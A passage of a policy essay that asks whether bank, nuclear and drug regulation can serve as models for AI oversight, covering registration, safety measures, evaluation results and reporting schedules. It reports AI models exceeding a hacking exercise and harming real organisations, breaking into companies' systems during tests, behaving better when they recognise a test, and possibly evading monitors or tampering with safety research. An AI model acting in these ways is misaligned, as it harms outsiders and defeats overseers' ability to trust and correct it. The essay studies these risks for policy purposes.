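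This history counts against the strictest version of the sceptics' argument, that reporting and inspection are useless without every other part of the system. Under the 1906 law, officials started with limited powers and gained more as the science improved and crises exposed the gaps. Carpenter (2024) suggested in an earlier draft on the same subject, *Approval Regulation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, that governments could likewise try out parts of the FDA's system without adopting all of it.

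Europe's drug rules were once looser than America's, but Europe moved towards the stricter American standards, and many observers now consider its rules the tougher of the two. This is contrary to the common fear that companies will move to wherever the rules are weakest and drag standards down.

Learning from experience can be slow and harmful, as Carpenter and Ezell acknowledge. The 1962 requirement came 56 years after the 1906 law, and crises drove part of the change. If the first serious AI accident were irreversible, lawmakers would have no chance to apply what they learned from it.

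### Whether governments could run the four main schemes

Guha and colleagues, a team of mostly Stanford lawyers and computer scientists, apply a similar argument to disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing. For each, they ask whether the necessary technical methods exist and whether a government agency could run the scheme.

By disclosure they mean giving information to the public, and their main example is securities law. Public companies publish accurate accounts partly because shareholders can sue over false ones. Analysts turn the accounts into advice that ordinary investors can follow, and investors who dislike what they learn can sell their shares. The AI Disclosures Project (2025) is more confident that disclosure works, but gives a similar reason, that published facts support auditors, journalists and the enforcement of securities law. Confidential reports, such as those ARI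 proposes, would not reach most of these readers.

The research that Guha and colleagues cite does not show that official enforcement is always necessary. One study of international accounting rules found that the benefits were concentrated in places that strengthened enforcement at the same time. A study of hedge funds found benefits without enforcement, apparently because their investors were sophisticated enough to use the information. A missing condition may therefore do no harm if something else can replace it. But it does seem necessary that somebody can check the information. In 1994, congressional auditors concluded that the accuracy of about 500,000 US food labels would depend largely on the food industry.

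Registration means telling the government that a company or product exists, so officials need a rule for what to register. In 2020 the White House ordered federal agencies to list their uses of AI. At most half of the agencies with known uses published a list, and Customs and Border Protection initially left out its face-scanning system. The agencies disagreed about what counted as AI even though they had no trade secrets to protect from rivals. Private developers would have more reason to interpret a definition narrowly. They could also train a model to do badly on whichever test determined whether it had to be registered.

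Guha and colleagues still see a practical use for a register. If three hospitals each reported a fault in an AI system, officials would need to know whether it was the same system. A register would identify each system, so officials could connect the reports and contact the right developer.

Licensing demands more of officials, because they must decide what is safe enough before anyone can proceed. Stanford HAI's *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem*, a policy brief on the same research, estimates that setting up an agency and clear standards would take months if not years. It also warns that licensing could strengthen the largest companies by imposing costs that smaller ones cannot afford. This concern applies less to the state laws on frontier AI, which place their heaviest duties on large developers.

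Guha and colleagues found no federal agency with the staff and authority to audit AI systems. Private auditors could do it, but it is hard to keep them independent of the companies they audit. Illinois's yearly audits will be an early test.

The team's recommendations are less sceptical than its analysis. It advises against a new all-purpose AI agency, but favours public oversight of private auditors and reports of harmful events like those the FDA collects for drugs. It argues that officials know too little about AI's risks, and that reports are a comparatively cheap way to learn about them.

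### Systems that officials do not know exist

Even a well-staffed agency can ask only about activities it knows about. A power company needs permission before it builds a reactor, and a drug sponsor must send the FDA its trial plan before the first patient takes the drug. In both cases, officials learn of the hazard before anyone is exposed to it. Kwon and Casper argue that internal deployment of AI models reverses this order. Customers and researchers can see what a released model does, but outsiders may have no sign that a model exists if the developer uses it only inside the company.

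Whether a law covers an AI system may depend on how much computing power the developer used to train it, what it can do and how the company uses it. But officials may be unable to demand those facts until they have shown that the law applies. Kwon and Casper illustrate the problem with the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025. It would let the Department of Energy request a developer's code, training data and model weights. However, a company that never released its model could violate the act for years, because the department would not know to send it a request.

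The systems outsiders don't see may also be riskier than the ones they do. Developers often keep versions of their models that do not refuse harmful requests, because researchers find these versions useful. An internal model may also be able to change the company's software or start training another model, which a customer's chatbot cannot do.

The circle is hardest to escape when officials have never heard of the developer. They already know of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, so if the law gave them a general right to information, they could ask each company to list every model it was using internally, just as a bank examiner can ask for a list of loans without knowing who the borrowers are. They would still need to check that the list was complete. A bank examiner can compare a bank's records with those of its customers and other banks. Firms that rent out computing power might notice a very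 large training run, as Carpenter and Ezell suggest, but a developer that owns its data centres would not need to rent from them. Officials would then depend heavily on inspections and on employees willing to speak up.

A national register of models would solve only part of this. *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) proposes one that would be confidential to the government. Developers would have to register their most advanced models before deploying them in the country, describing each model's size, training data, test results and known risks. Businesses that bought access would have to check the registration, so officials could halt a dangerous model by suspending its registration. Thousands of customers would then help enforce the law, but a model used only by its developer would have no customers to check its registration. New York's disclosure statements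 have a different gap, because they will not list a developer's models.

### Regulating the company instead of the model

Ball and Ramakrishnan answer part of the sceptics' case by basing legal duties on the company rather than the model. Their illustrative law would cover any company that spent, or planned to spend, more than $1 billion in a calendar year on research and development of general-purpose AI. It could then apply to the company's security, staff vetting and internal use of AI, as well as the models it sold.

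One argument for regulating AI developers rather than individual models compares banks with drug makers. A drug changes little after it leaves the factory, so it makes sense to regulate the product. A bank's internal failure can make a safe financial product dangerous overnight, so regulators concentrate on the bank. On this view, AI resembles banking because a model's safety depends on how the developer monitors and changes it. Rules based on training compute, the computing power used to build a model, can also miss important advances. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that outperformed many larger ones at mathematics and coding. It was almost certainly trained with too little computing power to be covered by a bill that California's governor vetoed that month.

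Under this approach, a developer would report at regular intervals on any major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies it had found in its models. Between those reports, it would disclose any major decision likely to increase capabilities substantially or create a serious risk. Nobody would have to decide whether the result was a new model or a change to an old one. The approach also avoids giving developers a reason not to look for dangerous capabilities, which they would have if the law applied only to those that had found one.

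This deals well with the problem of defining the product, at least for deciding who must report. It also gives officials a company to question about its internal systems. The American state laws do this only partly, because they don't cover a developer until it trains a model above the computing threshold.

The approach helps much less with measurement, as Ball and Ramakrishnan concede. Someone must still judge whether a decision is likely to bring a "substantial capability gain", and two companies could judge similar projects differently. Officials would also need to tell models apart when they studied incidents. A developer could number every version, but the numbers would not show whether a fault in one version was likely to appear in another.

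A company might try to avoid the law by dividing its spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan think this would be easy to spot in such a small industry, and courts and regulators already have ways to treat related companies as one. But they admit that they have no very good answer for developers behind the frontier. If cheaper models became able to help people make biological weapons, many of the companies building them would spend too little for the law to apply.

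### Less regulation or different regulation

Some sceptics conclude that governments should hold back. *Rules for Robots*, from the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, warns against choosing solutions before anyone understands the problem, and gives a federal AI agency and the licensing of advanced products as examples of ambitious proposals. Stated US federal policy has also favoured restraint. According to a 2026 Hoover Institution paper, an executive order in June 2026 invited developers to share models voluntarily with federal evaluators, and specified that it should not be read as authorising compulsory licensing.

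Other critics want different or stronger oversight. Kwon and Casper would extend it to internal systems, and they cite banking, nuclear power and drugs as evidence that officials can check confidential information without publishing it. Hadfield doubts that ordinary legal methods can cope with AI, and wants governments to build new institutions, including a market of private companies competing to provide regulatory services. Carpenter and Ezell take no position on whether approval regulation is the best policy even for drugs.

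These groups can agree that AI lacks important conditions and still disagree about what to do in the meantime. Those who want less regulation often prefer lawsuits and self-regulation. Carpenter and Ezell point out that a country can have both lawsuits and regulation, since drug makers can be sued and also answer to the FDA. A judge deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care would face much the same uncertainty about risk as a regulator, and usually only after somebody had been hurt.

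### When a difference between sectors matters

The sceptics show that AI differs from the older industries in ways that matter to some rules, but not that every rule fails. A difference between sectors makes a rule fail only if the rule depended on the missing condition. Even then, something else may serve the same purpose, as sophisticated investors apparently did for hedge funds.

The right to demand more information can work without two of the conditions AI lacks, a settled product and an agreed measure of safety. A bank examiner can ask for a risk committee's minutes without a definition of every product the bank sells or a figure for how safe the bank is. The examiner needs to know which bank to ask, and the bank must have something to lose by refusing or lying. An official could ask an AI developer for records of its internal safety tests on the same basis.

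The NRC's colour code for inspection findings does not transfer to AI. The colour the NRC assigns to a finding about a faulty pump depends partly on how much the fault raised the estimated chance of core damage. An AI regulator could use the same four colours, but without an accepted way to estimate how much a faulty safeguard raised the chance of a disaster, each colour would record only an official's opinion.

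## Whether there is a safety measure worth reporting

An agreed measure, such as the one behind the NRC's colour code, lets officials compare firms and fixes in advance what will happen when a figure crosses a threshold. Without one, a regulator that receives a worrying report must argue with the firm about whether there is cause for concern.

### How the older measures trigger action

A bank's capital ratio is its equity divided by its risk-weighted assets. Equity is the shareholders' money, which absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. Risk weighting makes safer assets count for less. Under the standard US rules, an ordinary business loan counts in full, most home mortgages count at half their value and Treasury bonds do not count at all.

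Suppose a bank has $8 billion of equity against $100 billion of risk-weighted assets, a ratio of 8 per cent. If it loses $2 billion on bad loans and the assets stay at $100 billion, the ratio falls to 6 per cent. The US minimum is 4.5 per cent, plus a buffer of at least 2.5 per cent. A bank below the combined 7 per cent faces limits on dividends, share buybacks and executive bonuses. At 6 per cent, this bank could pay out no more than 40 per cent of its recent earnings, and nothing if the loss had wiped those earnings out. Below 4.5 per cent, it would have to give its regulator a plan for rebuilding its capital. Officials may dispute whether the bank has valued its loans honestly, but nobody has to decide whether a $2 billion loss is worrying, because the rules set the consequences of each ratio in advance.

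Engineers calculate core damage frequency from the separate failures that could lead to an accident. Suppose a plant loses outside power once in 20 years on average. Its emergency generators all fail in one of every 1,000 such losses, and in a tenth of those cases the crew cannot restore power before the fuel overheats. This chain of events adds 1/20 × 1/1,000 × 1/10, or five in a million, to the yearly chance of core damage. Analysts do the same for burst pipes, fires and other events that could start an accident, allow for faults that could disable several backups at once, and add up the results.

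The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission rates a fault green if it raises a plant's estimated yearly chance of core damage by less than one in a million, and red if the increase is more than one in 10,000. A published scheme then sets how much extra inspection the plant gets.

Drug regulators have no single figure for all drugs. The sponsor of a late-stage trial chooses a primary endpoint, such as the share of patients who have a heart attack within two years, along with the number of patients and the statistical test. It does this before seeing any results, because a company that measures enough outcomes is likely to find an apparent success by luck. If it measured 20 unrelated outcomes for a useless drug, each with a 5 per cent chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one false positive would be 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 per cent.

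A drug that misses its endpoint usually isn't approved, although the FDA has some discretion. In 2021 it approved the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab because the drug cleared plaque from the brain, even though the agency's outside advisers had found the evidence of benefit to patients inadequate.

### What AI developers could report instead

Developers could report many things about their models. Delaney and colleagues sort them by means, motive and opportunity: what a model can do, how it behaves when testers tempt it to misbehave, and which systems it can reach and who is watching. They would ask similar questions about employees who might steal or misuse a model. An official could collect all of this now, but developers and regulators have not agreed on which results should require action. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, a former chief AI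 officer of the National Security Agency, a former chief AI adviser at the US standards agency NIST and a colleague write that there is "no settled science of frontier assessment".

#### Capability tests

Capability tests come closest to a common measure, because several developers can run the same test. But a test saturates, or stops distinguishing between models, once they get nearly everything right. According to the investment site Webull, Anthropic said in 2026 that its most concrete tests of AI research ability had begun to saturate, and that it was less confident than before in rating the risk from automated research as low.

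Results can become very imprecise even before that point. In March 2026, the evaluation organisation METR estimated that an early version of Mythos Preview had a time horizon of at least 16 hours, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 8.5 to 55 hours, according to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*. A capital ratio with the same proportional uncertainty could be anywhere from 3 to 19 per cent. Testers can write harder tasks, but the new scores are then difficult to compare with the old ones.

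A model may also recognise a test and behave better during it, which researchers call evaluation awareness. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists as a limitation that this may be more common than the company believes. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, adds that it is hard to tell whether training has made a model safer or only taught it to score well on safety benchmarks. Banks also manipulate their figures, but an examiner's review does not itself make their loans perform better.

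A test's result can depend as much on the conditions as on the model. The UK AI Security Institute set Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise 43 times. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of those runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations. The testers had deliberately left internet access on, and Anthropic's usual safeguards for generally released models were off. The institute no longer leaves internet access on by default. If it repeated the exercise offline, the rate of harm to outsiders would presumably fall from 21 per cent to zero, but the model would be no safer. A regulator could compare two developers' results only after specifying such conditions in detail.

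#### Incidents and monitoring

An incident that affects an outsider is harder to dismiss as a quirk of testing, but the number of incidents a developer reports depends on how thoroughly it looks. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes two searches for cases where its models had broken into real companies' systems during security tests. The first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three cases. It missed some transcripts of tests that had internet access, and Anthropic discovered a fourth case in August while gathering material for METR. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts. An automated first stage selected 9.2 million of them for its Claude model to review, and that review found no further cases as serious.

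If the law had penalised a developer for each incident, Anthropic's second search could only have increased its penalties. A regulator would have to ask how each developer searched before drawing conclusions from the count, because three incidents found in a narrow search could be more worrying than four found in a broad one.

A low number of alerts from the software that developers use to monitor their models' activity could mean that a model rarely misbehaves or that the software rarely detects misbehaviour. Developers can plant examples of misbehaviour and measure how many the software detects. That detection rate would be useful to a regulator, but only for the kinds of misbehaviour that developers thought to plant.

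#### The share of research done by AI

ARI would make developers report how much of their research is done by AI systems. Anthropic has tried to assess this partly by surveying its staff, and its experience shows how much such a measure depends on the questions asked. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and its weaker models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) reviewed the argument and found that the survey had too few respondents, overly coarse answer options and a flawed framing. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed with the conclusion, but relied on later evidence, including its own tests of the model and the lack of public reports that the model had automated any important field.

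METR later saw extensive private data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but this better access did not settle the matter. Much of the evidence that Anthropic redacted from the published version had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it.

They also disagreed about whether Anthropic's models had crossed its early-warning threshold for automated research, which depends on whether the pace of progress has doubled from what it was before AI assistance. The company judged that its models had not reached it by mid-July. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. A bank can at least calculate its capital ratio from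 its accounts, but to apply a threshold like this one, someone has to estimate how fast the company would have progressed without AI, which nobody can observe.

### METR's October 2026 review

A separate METR review examined the risk that a model with wide access inside an organisation might tamper with the organisation's systems or decisions, for instance by altering safety research results. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed Anthropic's argument that this risk was low as of July 2026. They worked only from the company's internal version of its August report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages, but did neither.

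Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk. They based this mainly on the models' limited abilities, and less on the company's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples Anthropic had kept out of the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

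The structure of Anthropic's argument helps to explain their doubt. Anthropic first claims that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to get round the company's oversight on purpose. The absence of serious misbehaviour in the company's records is reassuring only if that claim is true, because otherwise the records would look much the same until something went badly wrong. Anthropic grades most of its later claims in words such as "unlikely" and "somewhat likely", which a regulator could not easily turn into a trigger like the 7 per cent line for banks.

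The reviewers' main reason for reassurance also gets weaker with each more capable model. METR had relied on another temporary reassurance when it reviewed an earlier Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6. It was confident that the risk was very low partly because the model had been in public use for weeks without a major incident, and a model used only inside the company would have no such record.

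Even so, the October review is good evidence for giving officials access. Jurkovic and colleagues learned something important about Anthropic's monitoring from examples the public could not see, without needing an agreed measure of safety.

### Regulation often came before the measure

Advocates of early reporting can fairly reply that banks and reactors had regulators long before they had the measures described above. America's first large commercial nuclear plant began producing power in 1957, and for almost two decades officials licensed reactors without a full estimate of how likely a core was to melt. They asked designers to show that a plant could survive specified accidents and had backups in case equipment failed.

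The Reactor Safety Study gave the first full estimate in 1975, when more than 50 power reactors were already running in the United States. Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at MIT, led the study for the NRC and its predecessor. His team analysed two plants and estimated the chance of a core melt at about one in 20,000 per reactor per year. In 1978, outside reviewers praised the method but found that the study had greatly understated its uncertainty. The NRC withdrew its endorsement of the study's summary in January 1979. Two months later, a stuck valve and operators' mistakes led to the accident at Three Mile Island. The study had given small leaks and human error more weight than the licensing rules did, so its method gained support after the accident despite the doubts about its numbers. The NRC began colour-coding inspection findings across the industry in 2000.

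Nuclear plants filed reports before anyone agreed on the measure, and those reports later helped to develop it. NRC contractors reviewed about 19,400 event reports from 1969 to 1979 and identified 169 events that could have been early steps towards severe core damage. This is the best historical argument for making AI developers report now, since later researchers may need records that officials cannot yet interpret.

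A standard for bank capital took even longer to develop. Federal officials have examined national banks since the 1860s, but US regulators did not adopt explicit minimum capital ratios until 1981. Orders issued without a settled standard could fail in court. In *First National Bank of Bellaire v. Comptroller of the Currency* (1983), a federal appeals court set aside part of an order that told a Texas bank to raise its capital, because the regulator had not shown that the existing amount was inadequate. Later that year, Congress gave regulators express power to set minimum levels. International rules that weighted assets by risk followed in 1988.

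#### When the agreed measure is wrong

Banks and their regulators also agreed on value at risk, or VaR, but it failed in the 2008 crisis. VaR is the loss that a portfolio should exceed on only a small share of days. If a bank's one-day VaR is $50 million at the 99 per cent level, the bank should lose more than that on about one trading day in 100, or two or three days a year. From the late 1990s, regulators let large banks use their own VaR models to help set the capital they held against trading losses.

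Many of the models relied on data from recent, calm years and badly underestimated losses on mortgage securities. VaR also doesn't measure how large the losses will be on the worst days. A portfolio that loses $60 million on those days can have the same VaR as one that loses $6 billion. The Basel Committee, which sets international bank standards, later decided to replace VaR with a measure that averages the losses on the worst days.

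Capital ratios can mislead too. Silicon Valley Bank's parent company reported a ratio of about 12 per cent at the end of 2022, less than three months before the bank failed. The rules had let the company leave out large unrealised losses on its bonds. A poor measure adopted early might likewise give an AI regulator false reassurance while developers trained their models to score well on it.

Banks could test VaR by counting the days on which they lost more than the model predicted. If there were far more than two or three such days in a year, the model was wrong. Nobody can test an estimate of catastrophic AI risk this way, because there have been no catastrophes to count. Core damage is also rare, but pumps and generators fail often enough for engineers to estimate the inputs to the risk calculation from experience.

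Early reactor regulators could measure pressure, temperature and radiation before they had an overall measure of safety, and they knew that fuel would overheat if it lost its coolant. AI researchers have fewer such measurements and facts, and they know less about how to combine them. Reactor analysts can allow for a flood that disables several backup generators at once, but it is harder to allow for a model that might learn to avoid several monitors at once.

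#### Secrecy and the development of measures

Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, argues that it is too early to talk about verifying developers' safety claims because the claims are too vague to prove or disprove. She wants researchers to produce far more evidence first and to publish as much of it as possible. Developers mostly learn about each other's safety methods from public documents, because sharing details privately with competitors is legally and socially awkward. Publication would also bring in scientists who do not profit from faster progress and let them judge whether an evaluator had done its job well.

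Outside reviewers could find the flaws in the Reactor Safety Study because they could read it. If AI developers sent their evidence only to a regulator, few people outside the regulator could correct its methods. Cotra accepts that commercial secrets make full openness impossible. When METR worked at Anthropic, it could publish its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the supporting evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster.

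A regulator could reduce the conflict by publishing test methods and definitions while keeping each company's results confidential. Scientists could then criticise the measure without seeing those results, but they would still lack the data to show how well it worked on the most advanced models.

### Judging the process instead of the model

Wills and Bennett think supervisors can judge how well a company manages risk, so they would not wait for a safety measure. Evidence from banking gives their view some support. In March 2008, the Senior Supervisors Group, financial regulators from five countries, compared how large banks and securities firms had coped with the first months of the financial crisis. Those that did better had generally shared information across the firm early and used several measures of risk instead of relying on one. An examiner could look for these practices without a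 single safety score. However, the supervisors drew these lessons after the losses had begun.

METR's review of the February staff survey was a small test of the same approach in AI. METR did not need to know how dangerous the model was to see that the sample was too small and that Anthropic had miscounted an answer. A supervisor could have ordered a better survey on those grounds. But the faults in the survey could not show whether the risk was low, and METR had to rely on other evidence to judge that.

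US bank regulators' guidance on judging how banks manage their models does not cover generative AI. The guidance concerns the statistical models that banks use for tasks such as estimating credit losses. It covers developing and validating a model, monitoring its results and assigning responsibility for it. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation revised it on 17 April 2026. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) excludes both generative AI and agentic AI, meaning systems that carry out tasks with some independence, because they are "novel and rapidly evolving".

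The exclusion suggests that a new AI regulator would struggle to write better principles for the companies that build generative AI. These agencies had been issuing guidance on model risk for 15 years, and they were not ready to apply even principles, rather than a safety score, to banks' use of the technology. But the exclusion does not prove that the task is impossible, because the guidance defines a model as a method that produces quantitative estimates, which fits a credit score better than a chatbot. The guidance is also not enforceable, and the OCC promised not to criticise banks for departing from it, so the agencies were loosening their approach to ordinary models too. They planned to ask for information on how banks use AI, and the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell notes that banks must still manage the risks of generative AI under their general duties. An examiner can therefore ask a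 bank how it checks a chatbot's answers, but has no detailed guidance for judging the reply.

A practice from drug trials could make judgements of process firmer. A drug trial's sponsor names the trial's endpoint in advance. An AI supervisor could similarly require a developer to state, before testing a model, which tests it would run, under what conditions, and which scores would delay internal use or release. The developer would have to report every result, including those from tests it later decided were flawed.

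This would not make two developers comparable, and a model could still detect that it was being tested, but it would make it harder for a company to change a threshold after seeing the score. Anthropic's August report announced new thresholds for both the automation of AI research and biological and chemical weapons. The company may have had good reasons for both changes, since tests do become less useful over time. Under a rule like the FDA's, it would have had to give those reasons to an official before it tested the next model, and report that model's score against both the old and new thresholds.

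## Whether reports can keep pace with AI development

Even if developers committed to tests and thresholds in advance, a law would still have to say how often they report the results. Sceptics are partly right that AI changes too fast for the reporting schedules used for banks, reactors and drugs. They often object that AI changes every week while the older industries change over years, so reports on those schedules would be out of date by the time they arrived, but this underestimates how fast a bank can fail.

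### How much a model can change between reports

A common measure of AI progress is the time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long skilled people take, that a model completes successfully 50 per cent of the time. METR estimates it by timing people on a set of largely software tasks and giving the same tasks to models. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. The best public models now have time horizons of up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers.

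If the trend continues, a horizon grows by a factor of 2^(m/3.6) over m months. A 27-hour horizon would grow to about 48 hours after one quarter and about 270 hours (nearly seven 40-hour working weeks) after a year. The table applies the formula to the intervals in the American state laws.

| Interval | Growth in the time horizon | Duty with this interval |
|---|---|---|
| 72 hours | 1.02 times | Incident reports in New York and Illinois |
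| 15 days | 1.1 times | Incident reports in California |
| 1 month | 1.2 times | None |
| 3 months | 1.8 times | Summaries of risk from internal use |
| 1 year | 10 times | Illinois's independent audit |
| 2 years | 100 times | Renewal of New York's disclosure statement |

The incident deadlines are short enough that growth in AI capabilities hardly matters. It also matters little for the statement filed every two years in New York, which covers company details rather than what models can do. It matters more for the quarterly summaries and the yearly audit. An auditor returning to a developer after a year might find models that can complete tasks ten times as long as those at the previous audit.

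The formula implies average growth of only 4 or 5 per cent a week, but horizons rise in steps, when a developer finishes a better model or improves an old one. A quarterly report could therefore be accurate for ten weeks and badly out of date for the last two.

The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more certain than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data, allowing for uncertainty about how long people need for each task, and the doubling time moved by less than 10 per cent in every variation. Even with a 10 per cent error in the doubling time, growth would be fast, at between about 8 and 13 times a year. But if the people METR timed were faster or slower than is typical, by as much as people ordinarily differ, every horizon could be wrong by a factor of 2.3. A 27-hour horizon might then really be 12 hours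 or 62. The doubling time could also change if METR timed stronger people on the harder tasks, which the reanalysis could not test.

### Why a longer horizon is not the same as more risk

The time horizon is the length of task that a model completes in half its attempts. It does not measure whether the model would try to do harm, what systems it can reach or whether anyone would notice, so a tenfold rise does not make a disaster ten times as likely.

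It also covers some abilities better than others. METR's update included tasks that require judgement, and models did worse on them, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The research group Epoch AI found that recent acceleration was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check an answer and developers can train models on the result. It cautioned that progress in other abilities may not have sped up as much.

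Risk can also rise while the time horizon on METR's chart stays the same. A developer might let an existing model change its training software without a person's approval, or remove the safeguards from a copy. Neither decision would affect the chart, and a reporting schedule tied only to capability would not trigger a report on either.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

An official trying to keep up with a developer would want to know whether the developer's progress was speeding up. METR's assessment of Anthropic is the most detailed public attempt to find out. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on test scores, training compute, staffing and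 the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models. METR did not have unrestricted access to the company's systems or its unreleased models, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026).

METR estimated that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The estimate relied partly on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks into one scale. METR's central estimate was that progress on this index had become 1.9 times as fast, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

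The answer depended on how METR did the analysis. Reasonable alternatives gave results from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and including models from all developers gave 1.4 times. Bot Mutiny reports that METR offered two explanations for the lower figure: Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later gains, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models.

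METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. It tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the current speed-up to AI assistance, but thought other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025. It found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

Outsiders cannot check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence. METR kept the right to say that Anthropic had made redactions and whether important findings depended on the missing material. Pip White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, wrote to the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee on 4 December, declining to share the full report because the missing material was commercially sensitive. She accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard to verify. The committee's chair, Liam Byrne (2026),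 replied the same day that commercial sensitivity was a reason not to publish the report but did not rule out sharing it in confidence. He asked for a confidential copy by 11 December.

Confidential reporting depends on Byrne's distinction. A bank could not withhold a document from an examiner on the grounds that its competitors would like to read it.

The assessment also gives an idea of how long expert scrutiny takes. METR needed 11 weeks at a cooperative company, and on the current trend time horizons would grow to about 1.6 times their length in that period. METR's review of Anthropic's claims about its models as of 15 July appeared on 5 November, by which time the trend implied horizons twice as long. Monthly reports from Anthropic would have given METR newer figures but no more time to interpret them.

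White's letter mentions that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed a legal speed limit on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better ones. Officials enforcing such a limit would need a much narrower estimate than METR could produce. If the limit were twice the old pace, they could not tell from an interval of 1.5 to 2.8 times that pace whether the company had exceeded it.

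### Silicon Valley Bank

Banking can move quickly. On Wednesday 8 March 2023, Silicon Valley Bank announced that it had lost $1.8 billion selling bonds and needed to raise capital. Customers withdrew about $42 billion the next day, roughly a quarter of its deposits. The bank expected them to withdraw another $100 billion on Friday, but regulators closed it that morning. Before Washington Mutual, the largest US bank ever to fail, collapsed in 2008, its customers withdrew less than $20 billion over more than a week.

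The weaknesses behind the run on Silicon Valley Bank developed much more slowly than the run itself. According to the Federal Reserve's April 2023 review of its own conduct, led by Michael Barr, its vice chair for supervision, examiners issued six findings in November 2021 about how the bank planned for a shortage of cash. In May 2022 they criticised its board, risk management and internal audit, and that summer they lowered its governance rating. In November 2022 they raised a formal finding about its exposure to rising interest rates. They also planned another downgrade, but the bank failed before they completed it.

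Barr's review blamed the bank's managers first, but also found that supervisors did not understand how serious the bank's problems were as it grew, and did not make it fix known problems quickly enough. The bank roughly tripled in size between 2019 and 2021, and supervisors were slow to apply the stricter standards for larger banks. The Federal Reserve had also loosened some of its rules after Congress changed the law in 2018. Staff told the reviewers that they had felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to gather more evidence before acting. In 2022, supervisors began preparing an agreement that would have required the bank to improve, and were still working on it when the bank failed.

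A live feed of withdrawals would have alerted officials to the run a few hours earlier, but it would not have shortened the 16 months between the first liquidity findings and the failure. If the current trend continued for 16 months, AI time horizons would become about 22 times as long.

Officials acted slowly while the bank could still dispute the danger. Once nobody could deny it, they moved quickly, and two days after closing the bank the government had guaranteed all its deposits, including those above the usual insurance limit. Most reports from AI developers will describe dangers that are still open to dispute, so faster reports alone will not produce faster decisions. Setting some decisions in advance would help more, as bank capital rules do by restricting dividends when a bank's capital ratio falls below a fixed level.

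### Four reporting schedules

Regulators could still choose a better schedule than a quarterly one. The main options differ in what prompts a report.

| Schedule | What prompts a report | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed calendar | A date | Officials can easily see when a report is late | A large change can fall between two dates |
| Material-change report | An important change | Officials hear soon after the change | The developer must notice it and judge its importance |
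| Safety-argument report | Evidence that undermines the developer's last case for safety | The report concerns risk as well as capability | The developer's original argument may be vague or weak |
| Live data feed | Nothing, because data flow continuously | Officials need not wait for a filing | Someone must know which readings are dangerous |

Reporting on a fixed calendar is simpler to enforce and verify than reporting important changes as they happen, as Charnock and colleagues point out. It also gives officials a reason to investigate silence, because they can easily see that a quarterly report is missing but may not know that a change went unreported. But a developer could use a new model in secret for six weeks between two quarterly reports. An early version of Anthropic's Mythos Preview was available inside the company from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the public announcement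 on 7 April.

ARI's proposed four-business-day report on AI research automation would narrow the gap between reporting and AI development. But a developer would have to decide whether a change matters, often from uncertain tests. Charnock and colleagues add that constant self-monitoring could strain a company's staff.

Delaney and colleagues would tie the report to a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is acceptably safe. A developer would first ask whether an internal system posed a higher risk than any model it had released, for example because it was more capable, had fewer safeguards, or reasoned in a form that people cannot read. If it did, the developer would ask whether the system's abilities, tendency to misbehave or opportunities to do harm had increased enough to undermine the last safety case. If so, the developer would have 14 days to submit a new case,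 in full if the old argument had largely failed and in part if only some of it had. A serious and unforeseen incident would also call for a new case.

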